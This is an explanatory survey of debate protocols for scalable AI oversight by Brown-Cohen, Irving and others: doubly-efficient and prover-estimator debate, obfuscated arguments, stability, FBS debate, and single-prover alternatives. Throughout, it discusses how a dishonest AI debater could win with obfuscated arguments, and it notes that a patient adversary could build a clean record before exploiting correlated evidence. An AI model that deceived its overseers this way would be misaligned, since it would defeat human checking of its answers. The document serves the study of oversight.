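# Criticisms of Jonah Brown-Cohen's debate protocols and the responses to them

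## The two main protocols, and the objection that led from the first to the second

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI safety via debate in 2018 as a method for training AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and the winner is rewarded. They hoped that lying in a debate would be harder than exposing a lie, so that a judge who could never have solved the problem would still reward the right answer. Game-playing programs are the precedent. No human can tell AlphaZero, DeepMind's Go program, which move to make, but anyone who knows the rules can see who won, and that is enough to train it.

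Jonah Brown-Cohen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, designs debate protocols with Irving, Georgios Piliouras and others. These protocols set what each debater may say, what the judge looks at and how much each side is rewarded. He proves that honest play wins under stated assumptions, and most of the argument about his two main protocols, doubly-efficient debate (2023) and prover-estimator debate (2025), is over those assumptions.

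### The judge as an oracle

In the 2018 theory, the honest debater might need to simulate an exponential number of steps to win, which no real system could do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) set out to remove this requirement in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They also wanted a theory in which human opinion counts as evidence that nobody can derive from a formula, so they model the judge's opinion as a human-judgement oracle, a black box that takes any single question and returns yes or no in one step. In the basic version, the oracle is never wrong and always gives the same answer to the same question.

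The debaters may also query the oracle. Their queries stand for predictions of what a person would say, which a language model can often make from its training data. Only the judge's queries take human time.

Some of the best-known theorems about checking the work of a powerful but untrusted computer, including IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem, become false when computations can consult people as a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues restore efficient checking by making two debaters compete.

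In this model, one debater, Alice, claims that the answer is yes, and the other, Bob, disputes it. A protocol has to satisfy two conditions. Completeness means that when the answer is yes, an honest Alice convinces the judge with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. Soundness means that when the answer is no, an honest Bob keeps the probability of a yes verdict at or below s, whatever Alice does. The definition requires c to be above one half and s to be below it. With an oracle that never varies, c is 1 and s is 0, so the honest side always wins.

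### Doubly-efficient debate

Suppose some procedure would settle the question in T steps, a number of which call for human judgement. The debate then runs as follows.

1. Alice writes out the whole run of the procedure, step by step, with her prediction of the human answer wherever the procedure needs one.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier entries it depends on, puts at most one question to the oracle, and rules for Alice if the step is correct and for Bob if it is not.

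The proof is short. If the correct answer is yes, an honest Alice has a correct transcript and Bob has no error to point out. If the correct answer is no, any transcript that ends in yes must contain an error, which Bob can find by running the procedure himself and comparing his transcript with Alice's.

The number of human judgements therefore stays constant however large T is. An honest debater needs O(T log T) computation, only slightly more than running the procedure once. Unlimited computing power does not help a dishonest opponent, because it cannot make a wrong step correct.

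The paper's running example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions tell Alice to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws and to keep only randomised trials that run for at least six weeks. Whether a flaw is "clear" is a matter of opinion, so an unaided reviewer would need a person to rule on study after study. In the debate, Alice makes all those judgements and gives her reasons, Bob picks the one he thinks she got wrong, and a person looks at that one. The result also covers cases where nobody has supplied instructions. Alice then starts by proposing and justifying a plan, and the debate is about checking it. People take part only during training. Once the system is in use, Alice's answer stands unless Bob raises a flaw.

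A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), proves that for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input in bits. The paper gives a figure of about 20 bits for a million-bit input, which assumes the constant of proportionality is one. The proof also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

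### When the reasoning is too long to write down

None of this reduces T. The honest debater must still produce all T steps, and a person must be able to judge each one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conceded in 2023 that their theorems cover only computations a human could have verified by reading the entire transcript. Brown-Cohen and Irving later made this the main objection to their own result in the forum post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024). An AI system may have learned fast rules of thumb from its training data. It could apply one of these rules in a handful of steps, while a human-checkable argument for trusting the rule might be about as long as the data. A guarantee of O(T log T) is then useless in practice, because even T steps are too many to carry out.

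They offer a partial answer based on the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that an ordinary computer can simulate any physical computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and the AI's reasoning are both computations. Anyone who accepts the thesis therefore cannot deny that the AI's reasoning has a human-checkable form, though that form may be polynomially longer.

A human version that is "only polynomially" longer can still be far too long to use. If the AI needs a thousand steps and the human version grows as the fourth power, Alice must give the judge a trillion steps, and the post itself considers an exponent of 100. Even the full version might not show that the answer is true. A person could in principle follow a neural network's arithmetic one multiplication at a time, but that would confirm only what the network computed. The answer may rest on patterns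 in data that no chain of small steps justifies.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), had met the same difficulty in debates with human debaters and judges. They observed that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write, in reasonable time, an argument that makes a layperson 90% confident. The expert's confidence rests largely on concepts they may trust from experience.

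### Recursion, and how obfuscated arguments break it

An obvious way around the length problem is to let Alice argue in her own compact terms and require her to spell out only the step that Bob disputes.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows how much debate reduces what Alice has to write. Suppose her compact argument has t steps, and each would take another t steps to explain to a human. Written out in full, the argument has t² steps. In a two-level debate, Alice writes her t compact steps, Bob points to one, Alice expands it into t human-checkable steps, Bob points to one of those, and the judge checks only that step. Alice writes 2t steps in total, so for t = 1,000 she writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. The saving grows with each further level of decomposition.

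This works only if Bob knows which step to challenge. In the 2023 protocol he always did, because he could check every step himself. But a compact argument may contain steps that neither debater can check, and a dishonest Alice can build her case from those steps.

Barnes and Christiano use prime numbers to illustrate the objection. RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge, is the product of two large secret primes. Fast tests show that it is not prime without revealing either factor, and nobody knows a fast way to find the factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the range from 2 to the number's square root, where the smaller factor must lie, into ten intervals and asserts of each that it contains no factor. Bob has run a fast test, so he knows that one of the ten assertions is false, but he can't tell which without making progress on factoring the number.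 He guesses an interval, Alice divides it into ten more, and they repeat this for about 300 rounds until a single integer is left. The chance that this integer is the factor is roughly one in 10³⁰⁰. In almost every run, the judge divides RSA-2048 by the integer, finds a remainder, and rules for Alice.

This is an obfuscated argument, meaning that both sides know it contains a flaw but neither can feasibly locate it. Bob can protest that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest Bob can say the same about an honest proof, and a judge who sees only one step at a time has a hard time telling the two situations apart.

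Barnes and Christiano did not think the prime-number case would defeat debate by itself. An honest debater could probably persuade the judge that finding factors is much harder than checking the primality test, so failing to find the flaw proves little. They worried more about how easily people produced the same kind of argument in ordinary language. They could construct obfuscated arguments for all of the physics questions they were studying. To defend a wrong answer, the dishonest debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, argues that the subclaim supports the answer, and repeats the process. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated false premises that nobody has challenged. This is some evidence that the problem is not confined to cryptography, though it comes from a small set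 of questions and from people who were trying to find such arguments.

It is still unclear how common such arguments are. One reader suggested under the 2024 post that they may be possible only in special circumstances, since the error has to be spread thinly over many branches, and that it may often be possible to recognise when this cannot happen. The authors' side replied that weak versions come up all the time, in any task of the form "find me the best X", where Alice knows that more work would produce something better. In most of those cases, a Bob with more resources can find the better answer. Factoring is different because there is almost no partial progress between having no idea what the factor is and knowing it.

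### The trapdoor proposal

In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed fixing this by letting Bob test whether Alice has the knowledge she claims. If she asserts facts about where factors lie, she implies that she can answer questions of that kind. So Bob multiplies two primes he has chosen and shows the product to a fresh copy of Alice that has not seen the debate. Because he knows the factors (the trapdoor), he can tell if the copy answers wrongly. If the copy fails the test, Bob may continue the debate on his planted question. If it passes, he has to go back to picking a step from the original argument.

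This works only if Bob can create questions with hidden answers and Alice cannot tell those questions from ones that arise naturally.

The authors supplied a counterexample to the first. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly work backwards from an output. In the puzzle behind proof-of-work schemes, the solver is given a string x and must find a second string w such that the two together hash to a fixed target. A solution is quick to check, but Bob cannot plant a solved instance, because producing even one matching pair is as hard as the puzzle. If the target is instead part of the question, planting is trivial, because Bob can pick x and w at random, compute their hash and announce the result as the target. Whether a trapdoor exists can thus depend on a detail that has little to do with how hard the question is.

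They also tried restricting the kinds of question allowed, by requiring that the negated version of each checking rule come up about as often as the original. Bob could then plant instances at will. But the negated version of "is there a path of at most this length between two points?" involves finding a path longer than that. Finding long paths that never revisit a point is computationally intractable, so the restriction would require answers that no debater could give.

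A commenter raised a simpler objection, that Alice could just answer "I don't know". Even a fresh copy of Alice would notice that it lacked the secret factors, and could behave differently from an Alice who had them. The authors' side conceded the point in a reply. For repeated answers of "I don't know" to count as evidence against Alice, the protocol would need an argument that the planted questions were similar in difficulty to the real ones, and the authors did not know how to formalize that similarity usefully. They could not make the protocol work. In the same reply, they promised a different protocol with better properties, presumably the one that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published in June 2025.

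### Prover-estimator debate

The new protocol no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, now the prover, still breaks claims into subclaims. Bob, now the estimator, says how likely the main claim and each subclaim are to be true. Alice can earn a small opening reward if her answer fits his first estimate. After that, she can expect to gain only by showing that his estimates are inaccurate.

The decomposition has d levels and splits each claim into q subclaims. The stability parameter ρ limits how much small errors about the subclaims can distort the claim above them. The reward ratio is r = 1/ρ. Rounds are numbered from k = d down to k = 0.

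Before the first round, Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability p̂ that the true answer is yes. A trusted random draw turns p̂ into a yes or a no, and Alice receives rᵈ⁺¹ if the draw matches her answer. Each round then goes like this:

1. Alice says whether Bob's current probability p̂ₖ is too low (+1), about right (0) or too high (−1).
2. She splits the current claim into q subclaims.
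3. Bob gives a joint probability distribution over the truth of all q subclaims.
4. A random draw from that distribution assigns true or false to every subclaim, and the rule of the decomposition works out whether the claim above them would then hold (1) or fail (0).
5. Alice receives rᵏ × (her +1, 0 or −1) × (that outcome − p̂ₖ), and Bob receives the negative of the same amount.
6. Alice picks one subclaim to continue with. Bob's probability for it becomes the new p̂.

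In the last round, the human-judgement oracle replaces the random draw, and a copy of Alice with no memory of the debate has to supply the evidence that the oracle judges.

Step 5 checks whether Bob's probabilities are consistent from one round to the next. Suppose Bob gave a claim probability 0.3, Alice said that was too low, and Bob's probabilities for the subclaims imply that the claim is true with probability 0.8. Alice's expected gain is then 0.5 × rᵏ. If she had said 0.3 was too high, she would expect to lose that amount. If Bob's probabilities are consistent, her expected gain is zero whichever she says.

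Under these rules, the prime-number argument earns Alice almost nothing. She says that RSA-2048 is prime and Bob puts the probability at zero, so she misses the opening reward. She then offers her ten intervals. Bob replies that exactly one contains a factor and that, for all he knows, each is equally likely to be the one. Every draw from that distribution has a factor in one interval, which makes the claim of primality false. This agrees with Bob's zero, so Alice gains nothing. She picks an interval, which Bob has given a 90% chance of containing no factor. He gives each smaller interval 99% in the next round, then 99.9%. When the judge finally tests a single integer and finds that it is not a factor, Bob's estimate is off by a vanishingly small amount, so Alice's reward is vanishingly small too. She can't exploit Bob's ignorance of where the factor is because she doesn't know either.

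An honest Alice also needs protection from a Bob who deliberately gives false probabilities, so the stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round. Suppose ρ = 4, d = 3, and the correct answer is yes, but Bob says 0.5. This halves Alice's opening reward, so she loses 0.5/256. If Bob then gives honest probabilities for the subclaims, Alice gains 0.5/64 from the inconsistency, four times what she lost. To keep his 0.5 plausible, he must be off by at least 0.125 on some subclaim. Alice then moves the debate to that subclaim, where the stakes are four times higher again. Eventually, either Bob gives honest probabilities or the debate reaches the human judge.

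The main theorem, Theorem 6.1, turns both stories into bounds. On completeness, suppose Alice has a decomposition that is stable and whose subclaims she can all answer correctly, and let each condition hold for all but a fraction γ of questions. Then she has a strategy which, on all but at most 2γ of the questions and against any Bob whatever, satisfies

expected reward ≥ 1/ρᵈ⁺¹.

On soundness, for every Alice there is a Bob, somewhat larger than she is, who holds her average over all questions to

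expected reward ≤ P[Alice's answer is correct]/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

Here η is a margin that Bob can shrink by spending more computation. Alice therefore does best by being right as often as possible.

This guarantee is weaker than the one from 2023. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side wins every time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Here Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and the theorem bounds an average payoff. The paper acknowledges that it does not prove the judge can tell who is right on every question. The margins are also thin. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/256, while an Alice who is wrong a fifth of the time can earn up to four fifths of that, plus η. For the bound to separate them, η has to stay below about 0.0008. The bound on Bob's size grows as 1/η², and at that threshold this factor alone exceeds 1.6 million. The proof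 shows that a suitable Bob exists but doesn't give a way to build him, since the construction uses the true answers.

Only completeness requires stability. If Alice gives an unstable decomposition full of subclaims that nobody can answer, Bob can still keep her reward low, so a dishonest Alice can't exploit a question that lacks stable arguments. But if an honest Alice has only an unstable argument for the right answer, the theorem doesn't guarantee her any reward for giving that answer, even if she and Bob both know it is right.

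## Do real questions have arguments stable enough for the proofs?

How many correct arguments prover-estimator debate leaves out depends on the exact definition of stability, which the authors have had to correct once.

### What stability requires

The original version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) defined stability with two numbers, ε and ρ. Suppose Bob's probability for each subclaim, given the truth values of the subclaims before it, is within ε of the correct answer (1 for true, 0 for false). The decomposition is (ε, ρ)-stable if the resulting probability for the main claim is within ρ × ε of its correct answer.

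With ε = 0.05 and ρ = 1/2, errors of up to 0.05 in the subclaims may shift the conclusion's probability by at most 0.025. If an argument needs all ten of its true subclaims and Bob lowers the probability of each from 1 to 0.95, the conclusion's probability falls to 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. That drop of about 0.40 is sixteen times the allowed shift. If the conclusion instead needs only a majority of eleven subclaims lowered the same way, it fails only when at least six of them do, and its probability drops by about six in a million.

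Without stability, Bob can lie about the conclusion by making only small errors in the steps. In the ten-step argument, he can give a true conclusion a probability of 0.60 while being off by only 0.05 on each step, so Alice finds no large error to expose in the steps.

In July 2026 the authors published a revision that corrects an error in the main theorem. They traced the error to this definition, which used conditional probabilities. The new definition uses marginal probabilities, meaning the probability of each subclaim taken by itself, and needs only ρ. It requires that, for every ε, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined as authors for the revision, found and fixed the error.

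The corrected definition accounts for errors that coincide. In the majority of eleven, Bob can claim a 9% chance that six subclaims, chosen at random, are all false. Each subclaim is then 5% likely to be false, but the probability of the conclusion falls by nine percentage points. So ρ is 11/6 for the majority of eleven, and it is 10 for the ten necessary steps. For a rule that depends on its subclaims at all, ρ can never be below 1, because Bob can always put probability ε on one set of answers that overturns the conclusion. The value ρ = 4 in the earlier examples of prover-estimator debate uses this corrected definition.

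### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments with Christiano in 2020, responded to the protocol in a June 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). She was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive oversight. She also found the paper's title "a bit misleading" and believed the authors would change it in the second version. The July 2026 revision has the same title, though its abstract refers to mitigating the problem.

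When another reader asked what sort of claim might lack a stable argument, Barnes pointed to any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs all its steps. The 2025 definition, with ρ below 1, excludes such proofs. The corrected definition admits them with a ρ equal to the number of steps, but the guarantee becomes almost worthless. With ten necessary steps at each of four levels, an honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of only 1/100,000.

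Another commenter gave the example of whether the largest human is male. Suppose sizes follow bell curves of equal spread, with about four billion people of each sex. If a random man is larger than a random woman exactly half the time, the largest human is equally likely to be male or female. If the figure is 55%, the largest human has about a 75% chance of being male. An argument that starts from comparing random people is therefore very sensitive to a small error. But Alice could argue from a list of the largest people on record, and the theorem requires only one stable argument. The difficult questions are those for which every argument she can find is unstable.

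Jacob Pfau, a colleague of Irving's at the UK AI Security Institute, asked Barnes to explain her verdict. He suggested that she might have known all along that obfuscation should threaten only completeness, in which case the result ought to be news to most other people who worried about obfuscation. Or she might think that proving a small Bob exists was too weak to matter in practice. Barnes answered that she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem. She said the 2020 post was about how to tell a certain class of honest arguments from dishonest obfuscated ones, and that she had never denied that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She thought the protocol didn't solve the examples in that post.

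The paper supports her view. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their protocol cannot distinguish true from false arguments when both use unstable decompositions, so it rejects both. This leaves Barnes's 2020 question unanswered.

She saw hope in the possibility that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for arbitrary claims or because debaters usually have a compact, stable argument for what they know. She thought counterexamples to the second reason were easy to find, and cited Christiano's case of unsupervised translation, in which a model learns a language without seeing translations and may know what a sentence means without being able to justify it to a person. But she allowed that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

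She also hoped for a protocol that could detect whether the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw if there was one. Mathematicians have concepts that let them quickly judge whether a proposed lemma is correct, but nobody has a comparable sense of where the factors of RSA-2048 lie. Such a protocol could accept large, unstable arguments when the debaters understood them well enough to find any flaws.

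Irving agreed with her comment and said he wanted datasets that probe for obfuscated arguments. Pfau suggested one built on questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?", where the debaters can see the proof and the judge can't. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater has to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence would look like in this setting.

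Barnes also pointed out that stability trades off against compactness. She cares about how quickly the judge gains evidence about who is lying as the debate moves through the tree. Irving accepted both requirements and added that Alice must know the correct answers to her subclaims. Without this condition, stability would be too easy to achieve, because one can rewrite a problem in terms of a polynomial over a finite field, whose values at many points all bear on the answer. That always supplies plenty of independent evidence, but Alice may be unable to compute it.

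### Stability from independent evidence

In the 2025 version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues offered a way to make an argument stable when there is enough evidence for each of its parts. They adapted an idea from John von Neumann, who showed in 1956 how to build reliable circuits from unreliable components by duplicating the components and taking majority votes.

For each human judgement needed to check an argument, there must be s other questions that bear on the same point, and the answer to each must be very likely to be right whatever the answers to the others are. The construction replaces every subclaim at every level with κ copies, each resting on separate evidence, and takes the majority. Each level multiplies the evidence needed by κ, so a debate of depth d needs s = κᵈ pieces per judgement, or 625 when κ = 5 and d = 4. In the caffeine review, Alice would need 625 independent ways to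 establish whether a single study's flaw is clear, and all of them would have to exist even though the debate examines only a few.

On this route, the authors' claim that stability matters only for usefulness and not for safety needs qualifying, as they acknowledge in their discussion. The majority vote creates a new question, and the soundness theorem protects the answer to that question. The new question has the same answer as the original only if the evidence is independent. If many pieces share an error, the protocol can reward Alice for a false answer that wins the vote. To establish independence, the judge needs separate knowledge of how the pieces of evidence are related, because asking the human-judgement oracle more questions can't establish it. The authors leave open how to get that knowledge.

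A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, calculates how shared errors affect the vote. According to the post, nobody who works on debate had checked it, but the central calculation is simple. If each of five pieces of evidence is wrong 5% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.12% of the time. If all five rely on the same flawed source, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, and using 625 pieces from that source doesn't lower that rate. Checking the pieces one at a time can't reveal the problem, because each has the same error rate in both cases.

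Even a slight correlation between errors limits how much more evidence can help. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.01, 625 pieces of evidence are worth about as much as 86 independent ones, and no number of pieces is worth more than 100 independent ones. The post's author suggests estimating the correlation from a prover's past debates, but concedes that a patient adversary could first build up a clean record.

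The July 2026 revision drops the majority-vote construction, which aimed at ρ = 1/2. The corrected definition rules out that value. Brown-Cohen and colleagues now rely on examples. They expect ρ to be a small constant wherever people weigh many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in empirical science and legal argument. For software, they suggest that Alice supply enough tests that no single test decides whether the code works. Their argument is plausible for a literature review but less convincing for a large program, where one bad line that no test reaches can cause a failure.

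### A debate in which Bob tests for sensitivity

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun, Lijie Chen and Brown-Cohen, 2026) made the test of stability part of the rules. Its protocol is called FBS debate, after fractional block sensitivity, which measures how easily a few hidden errors among the subclaims can overturn the conclusion.

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a depth d, a limit ρ on the sensitivity, and a rule for combining subclaims. Alice answers the question yes or no. Each round then goes as follows.

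1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and marks each one true or false. If her marks don't imply the answer she is defending, she loses.
2. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity at those marks. If it is above ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob draws one subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

After d rounds, the human-judgement oracle answers the one question that is left. Alice wins if the answer matches hers.

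To calculate the probabilities for his draw, Bob gives each subclaim a weight. He makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible while ensuring that every set of subclaims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. This smallest sum is the fractional block sensitivity, and dividing each weight by it gives the probabilities. If Alice is defending a false conclusion, the subclaims she has marked wrongly must form one of those sets, so Bob draws one of them with probability at least 1/ρ, even if he doesn't know which they are.

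The paper's example is a claim that holds if a majority of published papers support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of them do. If she is lying about the majority, she must have wrongly marked at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she cites in support. Bob picks one of these at random and has at least a 1/4 chance of catching her, so the sensitivity is 4. If she instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one wrong mark could overturn the majority. Bob would then have to check all 50, so the sensitivity is 50, and Alice loses at once if ρ is set to 4.

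Fractional block sensitivity (FBS) is the corrected stability condition in another form. Stability limits how far errors of size ε in the subclaims can move the conclusion, and Bob's weights show that this limit is ε times the sensitivity. FBS debate therefore handles the same class of questions as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is a dominant strategy. It still requires an honest Alice to know the answers to all her subclaims.

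A single debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and d = 4, that is 1/256, and about 770 repetitions, each requiring one human judgement, raise it to 95%. If every step involves 99 papers or other subclaims, the full tree has about 96 million endpoints. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement, but the debaters would have to work through the whole tree.

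### What no protocol can do with a black-box judge

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better on these decompositions. They treat an honest Bob and the judge as a single checker, which sees the whole tree of subclaims, can choose each question based on earlier answers, and may exchange any messages with Alice. If every step has sensitivity at least ρ and the checker asks the oracle at most m questions, then there is a second oracle that reverses the correct conclusion but changes the checker's probability of accepting by at most m/ρᵈ.

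When sensitivity is high, many different sets of endpoints can overturn the conclusion. A checker with few questions can't cover them all, so at least one set goes almost unexamined. The proof reverses the human answers in that set, which changes the correct conclusion, but the checker will probably not detect the change. To be right 90% of the time under both the original and the reversed oracle, the checker needs at least 0.8 × ρᵈ questions.

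For black-box judges, this makes Barnes's point about proofs a theorem. If every step needs all q of its subclaims, then ρ = q and ρᵈ is the number of endpoints in the tree. With ten necessary subclaims at each of four levels, a checker that is right 90% of the time has to ask at least 8,000 of the 10,000 questions, whatever the rules of the debate.

The theorem assumes that the questions at the endpoints are all different, since a single answer could otherwise settle many of them. It also counts Bob's questions together with the judge's. This matters for Barnes's second hope, because the theorem doesn't cover a Bob who has learned to recognise where a proof goes wrong and may not have to ask anything. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could get past the barrier by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. They also ask whether some other assumption about the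 judge would help, but they think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement, which is roughly what the methods behind IP = PSPACE would require.

### Proofs with a single prover

Liyan Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, proposed doing without Bob. They objected that debate needs two models of equal ability, both with the right incentives, one of which is truthful. Irving had already conceded part of this in the 2025 thread, writing that Bob needs to know what Alice knows and that a stronger Alice could make arguments Bob cannot defend against.

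Their main method requires a computation that is robust, meaning that its output stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The prover commits to a list of answers and proves interactively that the output follows from them. The verifier then checks a random sample against the oracle. If the output is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong, so a sample of order 1/ε is likely to include one. For ε = 0.01, a sample of 300 includes a wrong answer with 95% probability.

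Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable, because Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that single-prover proofs cannot work for all computations that consult an oracle. Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement because human judgement is prone to error and an output that depends on a few answers means little. If a task isn't robust, they suggest rephrasing the questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Errors that those people share would weaken the majority vote, as they do in debate.

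Guan, Kalai and colleagues made the method more efficient in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (October 2026). Their verifier saves the prover's state and returns to it before each question, so the prover can't adapt its answers to earlier questions. This works only if the prover has no outside memory that survives the rewinding. They tested the protocol with a simple image classifier as the oracle. On computations with up to 67 million oracle calls, the verifier made a median of about 76 and had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false output. So few random checks can be this reliable only if roughly 30% of the answers must be wrong before the output is false, which means the tested computations tolerate far more errors than most arguments do.

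Li and colleagues compare their condition, low fractional block sensitivity (FBS), with the robustness that Chen and colleagues assume. Robustness with parameter ε implies an FBS of order 1/ε, so it is a special case of low sensitivity in which Bob can sample all the answers equally. FBS debate also lets Bob sample some answers more than others. If an output depends on only one of a thousand answers, Bob checks that one and the sensitivity is 1, but the computation is not robust to a change in even 0.1% of its answers. Still, neither framework contains the other, because the single-prover method needs the entire computation fixed in advance, while Alice can develop her decomposition during the debate.

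Chen and colleagues have a second result that doesn't require robustness and uses only one oracle query. It applies when the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, an assumption strong enough that the lower bound doesn't apply. One can convert a database into such a polynomial by extending it to inputs that correspond to no actual entry. If the oracle is human judgement, the verifier would need a person's answer to an input that corresponds to no actual question.

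## Would training find the honest strategy?

Even if a protocol provably rewards honesty, training may not produce an honest model. To produce one, there must be an honest winning strategy that the models are large enough to carry out, neither debater can have a reason to abandon it, and gradient-based training must reach it. Irving made a similar distinction in a comment on the 2025 post. He asked whether the full computation that debate abbreviates would be safe even with small errors, and separately whether training for debate produces such a computation at all.

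The papers prove existence and equilibrium under their stated conditions. None of them proves that training gets there.

For prover-estimator debate, the equilibrium result in the 2025 version concerns Stackelberg equilibria, stable outcomes in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other plays a best response. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if Alice commits first and play is close enough to such an equilibrium, she answers more than a fraction 1 − 4ε of the questions correctly. Play is close enough when neither player could gain as much as ε/(2n) by switching strategies, where n is the length of the question in bits. With ε = 0.1 and n = 1,000, that limit is 0.00005, while a player can score up to 1 in the last round alone. Within that limit, Alice is right more than 60% of the time.

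The paper says that standard training methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria are sufficient. It suggests testing whether training has worked by checking if Alice's average payoff exceeds the known threshold. This test is reliable only if Bob is well trained. The bound on a dishonest Alice's payoff assumes a well-chosen Bob, and she can be wrong and still score well against a badly trained one.

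### How the proof finds Bob

The soundness proof needs a Bob whose errors Alice can't exploit. It fixes Alice's strategy and constructs him as follows.

1. Bob starts by treating every combination of answers to the q subclaims as equally likely.
2. The procedure looks for a test, built from Alice's own strategy, that can tell Bob's probabilities from the true answers by a margin of at least δ, averaged over the questions.
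3. If it finds one, it shifts Bob's probabilities to reduce that margin and returns to step 2.
4. If it finds none, it stops.

Suppose Bob gives probability 0.5 to a group of subclaims that Alice calls underestimated, and 80% of them are true. She gains 0.3 per unit of stake on average. The procedure raises Bob's probability wherever Alice would make that call, and repeats until no such test earns her more than δ.

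This is online gradient descent, which has a known convergence rate, so the procedure must stop after on the order of 2^q/δ² corrections. The finished Bob is a list of these corrections, which he applies by running Alice many times. He no longer needs the true answers at that point, but they are needed to build him, because each step compares his probabilities with them. Obtaining them takes exponential computation, and the authors say that their algorithm "cannot be run". A real Bob would have to learn from the rewards he gets in debates, and the proof doesn't cover that.

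The limit on his size is also less reassuring than it sounds. It is of order

q × 2^(2q) × n × d²/η².

The factor 2^(2q) appears because the construction keeps a separate probability for each of the 2^q combinations of answers. With ten subclaims, the factor is about a million. But in the 2025 theorem, q is on the order of c(8/ε)^c, where n^c is the length of the full human-checkable argument. At ε = 0.1 and c = 4, (8/ε)^c is about 41 million, so 2^(2q) has tens of millions of digits. Guaranteeing 99% correct answers instead of 60% would require ε = 0.0025, which would raise (8/ε)^c to about 100 trillion.

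This calculation starts from an upper bound, so it isn't a prediction about trained models. A neural network doesn't have to store every combination separately. In the prime-number example, one sentence describes Bob's whole distribution: exactly one interval contains a factor, and each is equally likely to be the one. Still, the theorem's statement that Bob is only somewhat larger than Alice describes how his size grows with n while q stays fixed. It doesn't guarantee that a Bob small enough to build would suffice.

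### Committing first, or honesty whatever the opponent does

The proof builds Bob against one particular Alice, so he may be out of date as soon as she changes. The theorem therefore has Alice commit first, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise training Bob for several updates for every update of Alice, so that she always learns from debates against something close to a best response. They don't say how many updates would be enough.

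FBS debate, the protocol of Li and colleagues, largely avoids this problem because honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that on every question it is best whatever the opponent does. An honest Alice with a suitable decomposition wins against every Bob, so she needn't adapt to him. The theorem guarantees Bob a minimum rate of catching false answers against every Alice, though a Bob who knew where the flaw was could do better by going straight to it.

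Developers could also program Bob instead of training him, since he only has to calculate the probabilities for his draw. The calculation is easy for a majority vote, but it could require a lot of computation for a complicated rule, because it has one constraint for every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion, and there can be nearly 2^q such sets.

Li and colleagues add that dominant-strategy equilibria are in practice much easier to train for than Stackelberg ones. They give no proof or experiment for this, but it is plausible, because honesty remains the right choice for Alice whatever Bob does. The result does not establish how strongly each debate favours honesty, or whether Alice can find a suitable decomposition.

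### Weak signals and untried strategies

With ρ = 4, a fifth level of decomposition cuts the guaranteed chance that FBS debate catches a lie from 1 in 256 to 1 in 1,024. An Alice who always lied could then win 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for an honest one. A trainer could run each debate about 3,100 times, enough for a 95% chance of catching a given lie, and count the answer as wrong if any run exposed an error. That would make the penalty for lying large, but each reward would require thousands of debates.

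Brown-Cohen and colleagues considered the same problem for prover-estimator debate. If a full argument has n^c endpoints and only one is flawed, a Bob who picks subclaims at random finds the flaw about once in n^c debates. Under their protocol, the expected reward gap between honest and dishonest play is of order 1/n, so they expect a useful training signal after order n debates. For n = 1,000 and c = 2, that is a thousand debates instead of a million. Fewer debates are needed because the argument is stable, meaning that errors smaller than ε barely affect the conclusion, so the protocol in effect searches (1/ε)^d possibilities rather than all q^d endpoints.

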